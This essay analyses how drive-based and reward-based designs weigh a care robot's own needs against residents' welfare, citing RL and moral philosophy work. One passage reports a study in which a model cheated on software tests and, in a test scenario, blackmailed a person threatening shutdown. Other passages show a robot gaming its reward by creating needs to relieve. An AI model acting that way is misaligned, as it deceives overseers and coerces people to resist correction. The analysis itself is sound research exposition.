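In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the changing weights come from the shape of the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed the theory to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Their reward is the fall in drive already described, multiplied by a positive scaling number β:

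r_t = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where D_t is the drive at time t. An agent trained on this reward tries to maximise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Substituting the definition of reward gives

β(D₀ − D₁) + βγ(D₁ − D₂) + βγ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. Collecting these terms gives

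βD₀ − β(1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, β or γ. If the drive stays bounded, so that the discounted sum of future drives is finite, the agent maximizes its reward by minimizing that sum.

The proof holds only if γ is less than 1. Suppose that Ann's discomfort produces a drive of 10. The robot can relieve it at once, relieve it one step later, or let it rise to 15 first. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 10, 9 and 8.5. If γ were 1, all three would be 10, because only the starting and final drives would matter. The robot would then be indifferent to how long Ann suffered, provided she ended up comfortable.

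A drive system with fixed weights is also a reward function. If D is the robot's own drive plus λ times the residents' drives, a designer can calculate the reward r from D and train the robot with any standard algorithm. The weights in D can stay fixed while urgency varies. If each drive is the square of a deficit, reducing a deficit from 8 to 7 gives a reward of 15, while reducing one from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3.

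Keramati and Gutkin contrast their definition of reward, the fall in a drive, with earlier models that multiply a fixed reward by the current level of deprivation. A care robot built on such a model could learn to neglect Ann so that it could then rescue her. Suppose it multiplies every change in her condition by her deficit at the start of the step. Letting her deficit rise from 0 to 4 brings a penalty of 0 × 4 = 0, and relieving her afterwards earns 4 × 4 = 16. If reward is instead the fall in a squared drive, the neglect brings a penalty of 16 and the rescue earns 16 one step later, which is worth only 14.4 with γ = 0.9. The multiplier k has the same flaw as the earlier models if the robot applies it step by step, since letting a full battery run down would bring almost no penalty and recharging it would then earn a lot.

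The way a designer combines several drives also has moral consequences. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is

D = (sum of |set point − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where m is a separate setting from the multiplier above. With n greater than m and both above 1, the formula reproduces a pattern in animals, which is that a strong need reduces the reward from satisfying other needs. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example.

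Let n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose the robot tracks its battery and Ann's comfort. If the battery is at its set point, reducing Ann's deficit from 3 to 2 lowers D from 9 to 4 and earns a reward of 5. If the battery has a deficit of 4, the same help earns only about 1.9. If helping also carries an effort penalty of 3, the robot with the low battery will not help Ann, even when no charger is free and it has nothing better to do. This is a poor feature in a care robot, though it may be realistic for an animal. The designer can avoid it by squaring each deficit and adding the squares, so that the same help always earns 5.

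### The case for needs that can be satisfied

An agent that tries to keep a need within a target range has no reason to pursue one good endlessly. Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* that this makes bounded needs safer than the open-ended rewards common in reinforcement learning. Too much food is bad for the eater, so a properly working food drive discourages eating beyond some point. Excess food also does not make up for a lack of water, so the agent has to attend to both.

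Suppose the robot earns 3 points for every hour with Ann and 2 for every hour with Ben. If it maximises the total, it spends every hour with Ann. Suppose instead that Ann needs six hours of company and Ben needs four, and that the robot minimises a drive equal to the sum of their squared deficits. It spends two hours with Ann, which brings her deficit down to Ben's, and then alternates between them. It stops after ten hours because further visits would raise the drive.

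Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for goals with no natural upper limit, such as earning money, so that each further gain counts for less. He also suggests treating safety objectives as soft constraints. The agent could trade off a small deviation against other goals, but the weight of a deviation would grow exponentially with its size.

Needs that can be satisfied remove one motive for extreme behaviour, but they do not limit how an agent keeps them satisfied. A robot that has to keep Ann's safety within a band every day has a reason to prevent anything that might push her safety outside it, so the robot might keep her indoors in case she falls. To avoid this, the band would have to be wide enough to allow for ordinary risks, or the robot would need a separate drive for Ann's freedom.

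### Tests of agents with bounded needs

Pihlakas built small simulated worlds to test whether agents can handle needs of this kind. Each is a 5 × 5 grid surrounded by a wall. In one, the agent just collects food. In the homeostasis task, it earns points for eating but loses points when it is too hungry or too full. Another task adds drink, which has its own limits. In the sharing task, two agents have a single food source that only one can use at a time, and each scores points for letting the other eat.

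He trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each in three network configurations. Every configuration had 100 trials of about a million training steps, and each trial ended with 100 test episodes of 400 steps. Because of cost, the language model GPT-4o-mini had one trial per task, with one episode to learn from and one test episode. The table shows average scores when the grid layout varied.

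| Task | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than chance when they had to keep food within limits. The handwritten rules show that the tasks are possible. Keeping the same layout throughout training and testing raised the best trained score for homeostasis only a little, to −72.91, but helped more with sharing, where the best score rose to −3.64.

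These results suggest that an agent may not learn moderation even when its rewards call for it. Some learning agents can regulate needs, however. Those in Yoshida and Man's coupling experiments learned to keep both themselves and a partner alive. The results may differ because Pihlakas's tasks award points for eating in addition to the penalties, whereas the coupling experiments reward only the fall in drive. Average scores can also hide rare, severe failures. Pihlakas mentions experiments in which an agent did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

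In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and tested language models on the numbers alone. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with how much to consume. In the homeostasis tasks, the level also changed by a random amount between −5 and 3 at each step, so a model had to consume about 1 unit per step on average to hold it steady. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance, so it lost 110 points per step when the level was 11 too high.

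Both models largely succeeded with one need. With two independent needs, they often did well for a while and then drove one need far above its target. One model consumed more at each step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting one need, and once a model neglected both. According to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a model that had failed in this way usually did not recover.

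The models had similar trouble with two unlimited goals. At each step, they could add up to 10 units to two totals that began at 110 and 120. Each additional unit earned less than the last, and an imbalance between the totals incurred a penalty. Both models frequently maximised one total and ignored the other. An explicit hint to balance the two helped considerably, though some runs still failed.

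Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified these patterns by reading the logs of individual runs. This made sense because a model might overdo the first need in one run and the second in another, and an average would make it look balanced. But the method gives better evidence of how the models fail than of how often. The paper's February 2026 version still covers only these two models, which date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to today's much stronger ones.

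The cause of the failures is also uncertain. One hypothesis is that the models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions. The models had plenty of room left in their context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so they did not fail because they ran out of space. A later abstract of *BioBlue* leaves open why the failures occur only when there are several objectives.

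Telling a language model about its needs is different from building drives into an agent. In these tests, the points were text that the model read, and nothing made it act on them. The results suggest that a designer who wants a chatbot with bounded needs would do better to calculate the urges in ordinary code, as Mikeda and Goertzel's formulas would allow, than to describe the needs in a prompt and rely on the model to keep track of them.

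### When helping stops too soon

Satisfaction prevents excess, but it can also stop an agent from helping people who still need help. Suppose a robot has one need, for the average welfare of fifty residents, with a set point of 70. If forty-nine residents are at 72 and the other, Ben, is at 20, the average is 70.96. The robot then has no deficit and no urge to help Ben, however large the need's base weight is.

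Giving each resident a separate deficit solves this problem but still conflicts with utilitarianism, which has no set point for welfare. A utilitarian robot would raise Ann's welfare from 80 to 90 if it could do so without making anyone worse off, but a robot with a set point of 80 for her would not. Worse, if its drive treats excess like deficiency, as Keramati and Gutkin's does, a robot that finds Ann at 95 earns reward by making her less happy. Bands suit particular goods that a person can have too much of, such as food, warmth and company. For welfare as a whole, the drive should respond only to shortfalls.

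An agent may also neglect other people when its own needs are urgent. In the example, this happens when the battery is below 10, which is likely when people need the robot most. On a night when many residents are ill, the robot works harder, so its battery runs down sooner and its effective social weight falls while there is still a lot to do.

Some research on language models points to a similar danger. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic of patterns of internal activity in a model that correspond to emotions. A pattern for desperation helped to cause the model to cheat after it had repeatedly failed software tests and, in a test scenario, to blackmail a person who threatened to shut it down. Nobody designed that pattern as a drive, but the finding suggests that a state resembling urgency can change how a model treats people even when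 its instructions stay the same.

Letting an agent's own needs become urgent has some merit. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines a vulnerable body as one whose condition affects the agent's ability to look after it, so recovery gets harder as the body fails. For example, a robot that runs out of power in Ann's room can't get back to the charger.

### Possible repairs

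A designer could set a minimum for the effective social weight. With a minimum of 0.8, the robot at battery level 5 scores recharging at 4 and helping Ann at −1 + 0.8 × 7 = 4.6, so it helps her. A minimum of 0.7 would be slightly too low, because helping Ann scores higher than recharging only if the weight is above 5/7, or about 0.714.

When the residents' multiplier m is 1, capping the robot's own urgency k at 1.25 has the same effect as the floor, because the effective social weight can't fall below 1/1.25, or 0.8. The two repairs differ when the residents' needs are mild. Suppose Ann and Ben would merely like some company, so m is 0.5. With k at the cap, the effective social weight is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the robot recharges. Under the floor, the weight stays at 0.8, and the robot risks a breakdown to keep them company. The cap is the better choice because it limits how much the robot's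 own needs can count but still lets the residents' needs count for less when they are mild.

Either way, the robot becomes less sensitive to its own emergencies. With a cap of 1.25, k stops rising once the battery falls to 17.5, so the robot weighs a gain in charge no more heavily at level 3 than at level 17. The designer might add a rule that sends the robot to the charger whenever the battery is below some reserve level. Pihlakas discusses a more general version, in which an agent first brings its safety objectives up to a threshold and only then pursues other goals. Such a rule protects whichever needs the designer puts first, so if the battery is one of them, the robot will leave Ann waiting whenever its charge is below the reserve, however badly she needs help.

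Anticipation could make these emergencies rarer. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared, and the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. An agent that learns from discounted drive reduction can do the same, so the care robot could learn to charge before the busy hours. This relies on predictable demand. When the animals got the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A robot that charged for a busy evening that turned out to be quiet might likewise keep Ann waiting unnecessarily.

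To stop the helping drive from running out, a designer could exempt it from satiation by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each helpful act:

r = fall in drive + T

Keramati and Gutkin use this formula to model overeating. In their simulation, agents ate more of a food with a taste bonus than of ordinary food with the same nutritional content, and they settled above their set point. A robot with a bonus for helping would probably help too much in the same way. If Ann's thirst is the square of her water deficit, each glass changes that deficit by 1, and the bonus T is 4, then the first glass beyond her set point earns the robot −1 + 4 = 3 and the second earns −3 + 4 = 1. The third would earn −5 + 4 = −1, so the robot would not bring it, but with no penalty for excess it would never stop bringing water.

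The bonus also lets the robot gain reward without lowering drive overall. The robot loses 1 by making Ann slightly thirsty, then gains 1 + 4 = 5 by relieving her thirst. It could therefore increase its reward by creating needs and then meeting them, much as it could when it multiplied benefits by deprivation.

A safer way to keep the robot helping is to give each resident a separate drive that responds only to shortfalls and has no bonus. Ann's drive can then reach zero without affecting Ben's, and the robot gains nothing by making either of them worse off. However, the designer can no longer be sure that the robot will rest. In an understaffed home some resident always has a shortfall, and fifty small drives can together outweigh the robot's own, so its battery still needs protection. The robot also stops helping Ann once she reaches her set points, so it will not do the further good for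 her that utilitarianism requires.

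## Prohibitions, rights and fairness in a weighted sum

Even if the weights are constant, enough of one good in a weighted sum can always make up for a loss of another, and anything without a term in the formula counts for nothing. Many ideas about fairness, prohibitions, promises and rights conflict with one or both of these features.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the care robot has a free hour. If it spends the whole hour with Ann or with Ben, that person gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If it splits the hour, it loses time moving between their rooms, and each gains 4. If we leave out the robot's own welfare, the possible outcomes for Ann and Ben are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

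Many people would choose the split as the fairest option. But let Ann's weight be w and Ben's 1 − w. The split scores 4 at any w, while an hour with Ann scores 10w and an hour with Ben scores 10(1 − w). One of those is always at least 5, so no pair of weights makes the robot split the hour. (If both weights were negative, the split could win, but only because it does the least good in total.)

The reason is geometric. If Ann's gain is plotted along one axis and Ben's along the other, outcomes with equal scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best outcome is the last one this equal-score line touches as it slides outwards. The line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) runs through (5, 5), and (4, 4) lies inside it, so the equal-score line always passes (4, 4) before it reaches the last outcome. If the split gave each person 6, it would lie outside, and the robot would choose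 it at any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Indraneel Das and John Dennis analysed this drawback of weighted sums in 1997 in the field of multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices between competing goals.

A utilitarian could reply that the robot should not split the hour, because the split produces a total of 8 instead of 10. Tossing a coin for the whole hour would also give each person an expected gain of 5, which is better than 4, but one of them would still end up with nothing. Equal weights don't give the robot a reason to toss the coin, since an hour with Ann, an hour with Ben and the coin toss all score 5. If the robot broke ties alphabetically, Ben would never get an hour.

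Curved drives can avoid this problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a deficit of 10, and the robot minimises the sum of their squared deficits. Spending an hour with one of them leaves a total of 0 + 100 = 100. Splitting the hour leaves each with a deficit of 6, for a total of 36 + 36 = 72, so the robot splits it. With plain deficits the totals would be 10 and 12, and the robot would spend the whole hour with one person. The curve builds in the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If the deficits already measure welfare, a utilitarian would reject that view.

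### Rules and small risks

Suppose the designer wants the robot never to reveal a resident's medical information, and gives each breach a penalty of 1,000. Any gain above 1,000 outweighs it. If selling Ben's records to a drug company would pay for improvements worth 21 to each of fifty residents, the total gain is 1,050, so the robot sells the records.

The same penalty makes the robot too cautious about small risks. If a conversation with Ann's daughter has a 1% chance of revealing something private, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the robot avoids the conversation unless it is worth more than 10. With a penalty of 100,000, the robot would refuse to sell the records, but it would also refuse any conversation with a 1% risk that was worth less than 1,000. With a penalty of 100, it would talk more freely but sell Ben's records for any gain above 100. A designer who knew the largest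 gain the robot could make could set the penalty just above it, but the robot would still be too cautious about small risks.

Lexical priority stops any gain in welfare, however large, from justifying a breach. The robot compares its options by breaches first and considers welfare only to break exact ties. However, if it compares options by their chance of a breach, it will refuse a conversation that carries a one-in-a-million risk of a breach, even to save Ann's life, whenever another option is safer. Almost everything a robot does carries some risk, so welfare would hardly ever affect its choice, and it might stay silent on its charger.

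An infinite penalty is even worse than lexical priority. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that one can restate an absolute constraint against lying, roughly, as each agent giving infinite disvalue to its own lies. But a 1% chance of an infinite penalty has the same expected value as a 90% chance, so a robot that calculated expected values could not prefer the safer of two risky options, as it could with lexical priority.

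The designer could instead tell the robot to ignore risks of up to 1%. But after a hundred independent conversations with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting the total risk per week would prevent this, but then whether the robot could talk to Ann's daughter on Friday would depend on how many conversations it had held since Monday.

### How an outcome came about

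Suppose getting out of bed is worth 5 to Ann, after subtracting any distress it causes her. The formula gives the same score whether the robot lifts her with her consent or over her objection. If a visit is worth 5 to either resident and the robot has promised to visit Ben, visiting Ann still scores the same as visiting Ben, although most people would think the robot should visit Ben because it promised to.

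The designer can add a term that subtracts 3 for each broken promise. The robot then visits Ben unless a visit is worth more than 8 to Ann. But if the term counts everyone's promises, the robot will break its own promise if doing so stops two other robots from breaking theirs, since it loses 3 and saves 6. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) discusses Robert Nozick's version of this objection. Nozick held that rights are side constraints, meaning that an agent may not violate a right even to prevent more violations by others.

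If the term counts only the robot's own promises, it no longer favors breaking one so that other robots keep theirs. But the robot would still break one promise today to keep two tomorrow. To rule that out, the term would also have to depend on when the promise was at stake.

### What a single reward can express

Computer scientists have proved related limits for reinforcement learning. A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

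One of their examples has the same structure as a fair rota. Suppose the robot helps Ann and Ben every morning and evening, one after the other, and the designer wants each of them to go first once a day, in either order. AB means Ann goes first in the morning and Ben goes first in the evening. If the reward depends only on the time of day and who goes first, it can't make both fair rotas, AB and BA, score higher than both unfair ones, AA and BB. AB and BA together contain the same four rewards as AA and BB, so the two pairs have the same total. If AB and BA score 10 each, for example, AA and BB must add up to 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more.

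Abel and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies can have different scores as long as they all score higher than the unacceptable ones. If only BB is unacceptable, a reward of 1 each time Ann goes first gives AA a score of 2, AB and BA 1 each, and BB 0. This meets the weaker requirement, but a robot that learned to maximise the reward would always put Ann first.

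The designer can solve the rota problem by adding memory to the state. If the evening state records who went first that morning, the robot can earn a reward for choosing the other person. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same states. A reward machine similarly tracks relevant past events and adjusts the reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards cannot.

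Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets of very different policies were harder to express. Their algorithm finds a reward for a given environment if one exists. But they also proved that a task can be expressed in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, so a reward that suits one care home may fail in another.

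In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents with several rewards, such as one for Ann's welfare and one for Ben's. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on the expected totals of those rewards only if a weighted sum of the totals gives the same ranking. The table shows four rules that fail this test except in special cases, and which of the three ways to spend the hour each rule would select.

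| Rule | How it ranks policies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | By Ann's total, with Ben's only to break exact ties | (10, 0) |
| Maximin | By the lower of the two totals | (4, 4) |
| Thresholds | By how many people reach at least 4 | (4, 4) |
| Constraint | Ann must reach at least 4, then maximise Ben's total | (4, 4) |

The rules compare expected totals, so maximin would rank a coin toss worth an average of 5 to each person above the split. The theorem is consistent with the example of squared deficits, because the curve there applies to deficits in the current state, not to long-run totals.

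Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. But training often produces an imperfect policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies also matters.

They also describe modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a designer might want Ann always to be able to reach her call button, whether or not she uses it. In one room, the designer could list every arrangement of furniture that blocks her way and penalise each one. A different room would need a new list, because no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment.

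### Restating moral theories as rankings

Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes, where the right act is the one whose outcome ranks highest. They call this consequentialising. Brown quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever is relevant according to the theory and build it into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad feature of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that an outcome in this sense includes everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the act itself.

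Rankings can also be relative to the agent. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. An impartial observer may prefer one broken promise to two, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank keeping his promise first.

A single weighted sum permits more than one act only when the scores tie, but most people think a person may either help a stranger or look after himself. A theory that the encyclopedia calls Schefflerian utilitarianism allows for this by using two rankings. One counts only other people's welfare, and the other counts everyone's but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. In the care robot's original choice, recharging scores 0 on the first ranking and 40 on the second, helping Ann scores 7 and −3, and helping both scores 10 and −50, so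 all three are permissible. Helping Ann carelessly, with a welfare of −2 for the robot and 5 for her, would be wrong because helping her properly scores higher on both rankings. The robot would still need some other way to choose among the permissible acts.

Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds that everyone ought to maximise, and proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

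- The same options are right whoever is choosing. A theory of rights as side constraints violates this, because you should prevent your own violation and I should prevent mine.
- At least one option is always right. A theory with absolute prohibitions violates this if someone can face a choice in which every option breaks one.
- If one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second is never right when the first is available.

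Brown's counterexample to the last condition is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the welfare of the best alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so choosing 100 is right and choosing 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cutoff falls to 80, and choosing either 100 or 80 is right. No single ranking can produce both sets of verdicts. A drive with a fixed set point does not have this problem, because a ranking can treat every outcome at or above the set point as equally good.

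Defenders of consequentialising can reply that each agent may have a separate ranking. Brown answers that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. This matters for the definition of consequentialism, but less for a designer, who can give each robot its own ranking. On dilemmas, Dreier replies that theories that allow them are implausible. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that even standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be consequentialised.

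Even if the defenders are right, their argument does not support the weighted sum, because a ranking can put (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10), or every broken promise below every kept one, without being a weighted sum of people's welfare. The most general method of consequentialising ranks the outcomes of all permitted acts above the outcomes of all forbidden ones, so a designer must already know which acts the theory permits in order to use it. Some philosophers still find consequentialising useful. Seth Lazar, for example, restates a duty-based theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to choices under uncertainty, which a care robot would face all the time.

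### Filters, thresholds and maximin

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, an early filter on actions, vetoes any action that violates set constraints. No benefit can outweigh a veto, but the designer of such a filter still has to set a cutoff for risk and decide what happens if the filter removes every available action, including doing nothing.

With lexical orders and thresholds, the robot can keep its drives as measurements but combine them differently. If Ann's safety has lexical priority over her comfort, the robot still measures both deficits, but their relative weight makes no difference. With a threshold, her comfort begins to count once her safety is good enough. A threshold is usually more practical, but a tiny difference in safety at that point can completely change the robot's choice.

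Maximin favours the person who is worst off. Winner-take-all does something close to this if the robot has one equally weighted drive for each resident and acts on the strongest. Maximin ignores the size of everyone else's gains, so it ranks (4, 4) above (3, 1,000). Its result also depends on whose welfare is counted. If everyone in the care robot's original choice starts with equal welfare, maximin over the residents makes the robot help both, since each gains 5. If the robot's welfare counts too, its loss of 6 makes helping both the worst option, so it recharges.

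Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built maximin into learning agents called RAWL·E, after the philosopher John Rawls. Four agents gather berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being is roughly how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carries. After each action, an ethics module checks the lowest well-being in the group. The module adds 0.4 to the agent's ordinary reward if the agent raised this minimum, subtracts 0.4 if it could have raised it but did not, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged.

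Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learning agents over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The table shows average results for a version in which each agent has its own plot and some plots grow more berries than others.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
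| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The improvement in the lowest well-being is large, but the difference in survival is negligible. Neither the total number of berries eaten nor the lowest number eaten by any agent differed significantly in statistical tests. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of maximin. To keep RAWL·E agents from receiving more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues gave them 0.8 for eating or finding a berry, compared with 1 for the ordinary agents. This lower reward itself makes throwing berries relatively more attractive. A comparison with agents rewarded for raising total well-being would show whether the improvement came from concern for the worst-off or from concern for others in general.

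RAWL·E agents still maximise a sum. Throwing a berry earns 0.5, or 0.9 if it raises the minimum. Eating it earns 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.4, which leaves 0.4, so throwing gives the higher immediate reward. If eating earned 2 before the penalty, it would give 1.6, more than throwing, and the worst-off agent would lose out. The bonus for raising the minimum is the same whether the improvement is small or large. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts different objectives on one scale and suggest combining it with explicit prevention of unethical outcomes.

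### Agents that depart from their orders

In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo test explicit prevention in simulated rescues. They compare an amoral baseline with four agents that can depart from an assigned task for moral reasons. Each agent drives a rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, and entering a hazard zone breaks a rule. The agent has orders to rescue one particular victim, can carry two at a time, and has 45 time units to reach each victim.

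The utilitarian agent scores a state by

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

and makes a detour to a nearby victim if the state after picking that person up would score higher than the current one. The deontic agent, named after the branch of ethics concerned with duties, sticks to its assignment but replaces a step into a hazard zone with a safer step where it can. The utilitarian-deontic agent makes detours only if they are both permitted and an improvement in U. The dutiful agent adds a third test, which is that it must still be able to rescue its assigned victim, and it makes at most one detour.

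Every agent faced the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. The table shows how often each agent rescued its assigned victim when hazards did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
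| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoid hazards never broke the rule, but obeying it led to some failed rescues. The amoral agent always rescued its assigned victim, while the deontic agent failed in nearly a fifth of the scenarios. When each step into a hazard zone took five extra time units, obeying the rule also saved time, and the deontic agent's rescue rate of 81.3% exceeded the amoral agent's 72.6%.

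The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 victims per scenario and the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.36, so protecting the assignment also saved more people overall. This is only weak evidence against utilitarianism, because the agents' detour rule covers outcomes only up to the next pickup, where carrying another victim adds 50 points, and can leave out the later death of the assigned victim. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would count that death and refuse some of the same detours.

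These agents have no needs or drives, but a care robot could use the same design. Its drives would rank the acts that passed the checks for prohibitions and promises. Among those acts, λ would still determine how much the robot gave up for Ann and Ben. Only part of its decision-making would use weighted drives, whereas RAWL·E uses a weighted sum throughout. The checks would stop the robot from selling Ben's records whatever its weights were. If every act failed the checks, changing the weights would not help it choose.

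## Comparison with agents trained on rewards

Researchers who give moral weights to a learning agent mostly put them in its training reward. They add a term for ethical conduct to the reward for doing the task, and the agent learns a policy that reflects both. This is mathematically close to a drive-based design, since a set of drives with fixed weights can serve as a reward function. But the weights shape the policy during training, and the finished agent may never use them again.

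Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work of this kind published before 4 January 2024. Their searches returned 605 results, which they narrowed to 48 papers (their introduction gives 62). They list 22 papers that changed the agent's reward and 8 that changed its policy function. Thirteen used multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each goal, such as delivering a parcel and not hurting anyone. The number of papers rose from 2020 onwards and peaked in 2023.

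### Ethical embedding

If the ethical term counts for too little, the agent learns to do its task and put up with the penalties. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, worked out how much is enough. Their method, ethical embedding, calculates the weight w in

total reward = task reward + w × ethical reward

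The ethical reward has a negative part, which punishes breaking norms, and a positive part, which rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy does better on either part. The designer wants the smallest weight w on the ethical reward at which every policy that maximises the total reward is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

In one example, the Public Civility Game, an agent on its way to a goal finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage at another agent, move it aside without hitting anyone, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent loses 1 for each step and gains 20 at the goal. The ethical reward is −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent and 10 for putting it in the bin.

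The algorithm first finds the policies that are best for some value of w. There are three, and the table shows what each is worth from the starting position.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Total | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 4.67 − 10w | below 0.24 |
| Move it aside | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | above 0.7 |

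(The bin is worth 2.4 and not 10 because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.7, a reward of 10 four steps away is worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4.)

The algorithm then selects the ethical policy, which is to use the bin, and finds the weight w above which this policy scores higher than the others. This threshold is the loss in task value divided by the ethical gain, or (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7. At 0.7, using the bin ties with moving the garbage aside, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward from each action, and the agent learned to take the garbage to the bin.

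They also proved that a suitable w exists in any finite environment where at least one policy is ethical. An unethical policy collects less ethical reward than an ethical one, so a large enough w will give it a lower total reward, however well it does at the task. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so the designer can choose a w large enough for every unethical one. This does not conflict with the limits on what a single reward can express, because the theorem only requires the best policies in one environment to be ethical.

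The condition that an ethical policy exists is demanding, because a single policy must do best on both parts of the ethical reward. Suppose the care robot can earn 30 for praiseworthy acts if it breaks a rule, at a penalty of 10, but only 15 if it keeps the rule. Then no policy does best on both parts, and the theorem does not apply. If the designer sets a large w anyway, the robot breaks the rule, because doing so earns a net ethical reward of 20 rather than 15.

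In the care robot's original choice, w plays the same role as λ. If the task reward is the change in the robot's own welfare and the ethical reward is the residents' total gain, ethical embedding sets w just above 5/3 and the robot helps both Ann and Ben, as the altruist does. The robot's own welfare only decides between policies that are equally good for the residents. A utilitarian designer would have to include the robot's welfare in the ethical reward as well, or set w to 1 by hand.

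Giving ethics strict priority can also seem excessive. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), applied the method to an agent that delivers packages near water. In one layout, a person has fallen in and cannot get out, but is in no danger of drowning. The agent could have delivered its package first by taking a slightly longer route to the person. It went straight to the rescue, as the method requires, although Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been permissible.

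### Why the weight has to be recalculated

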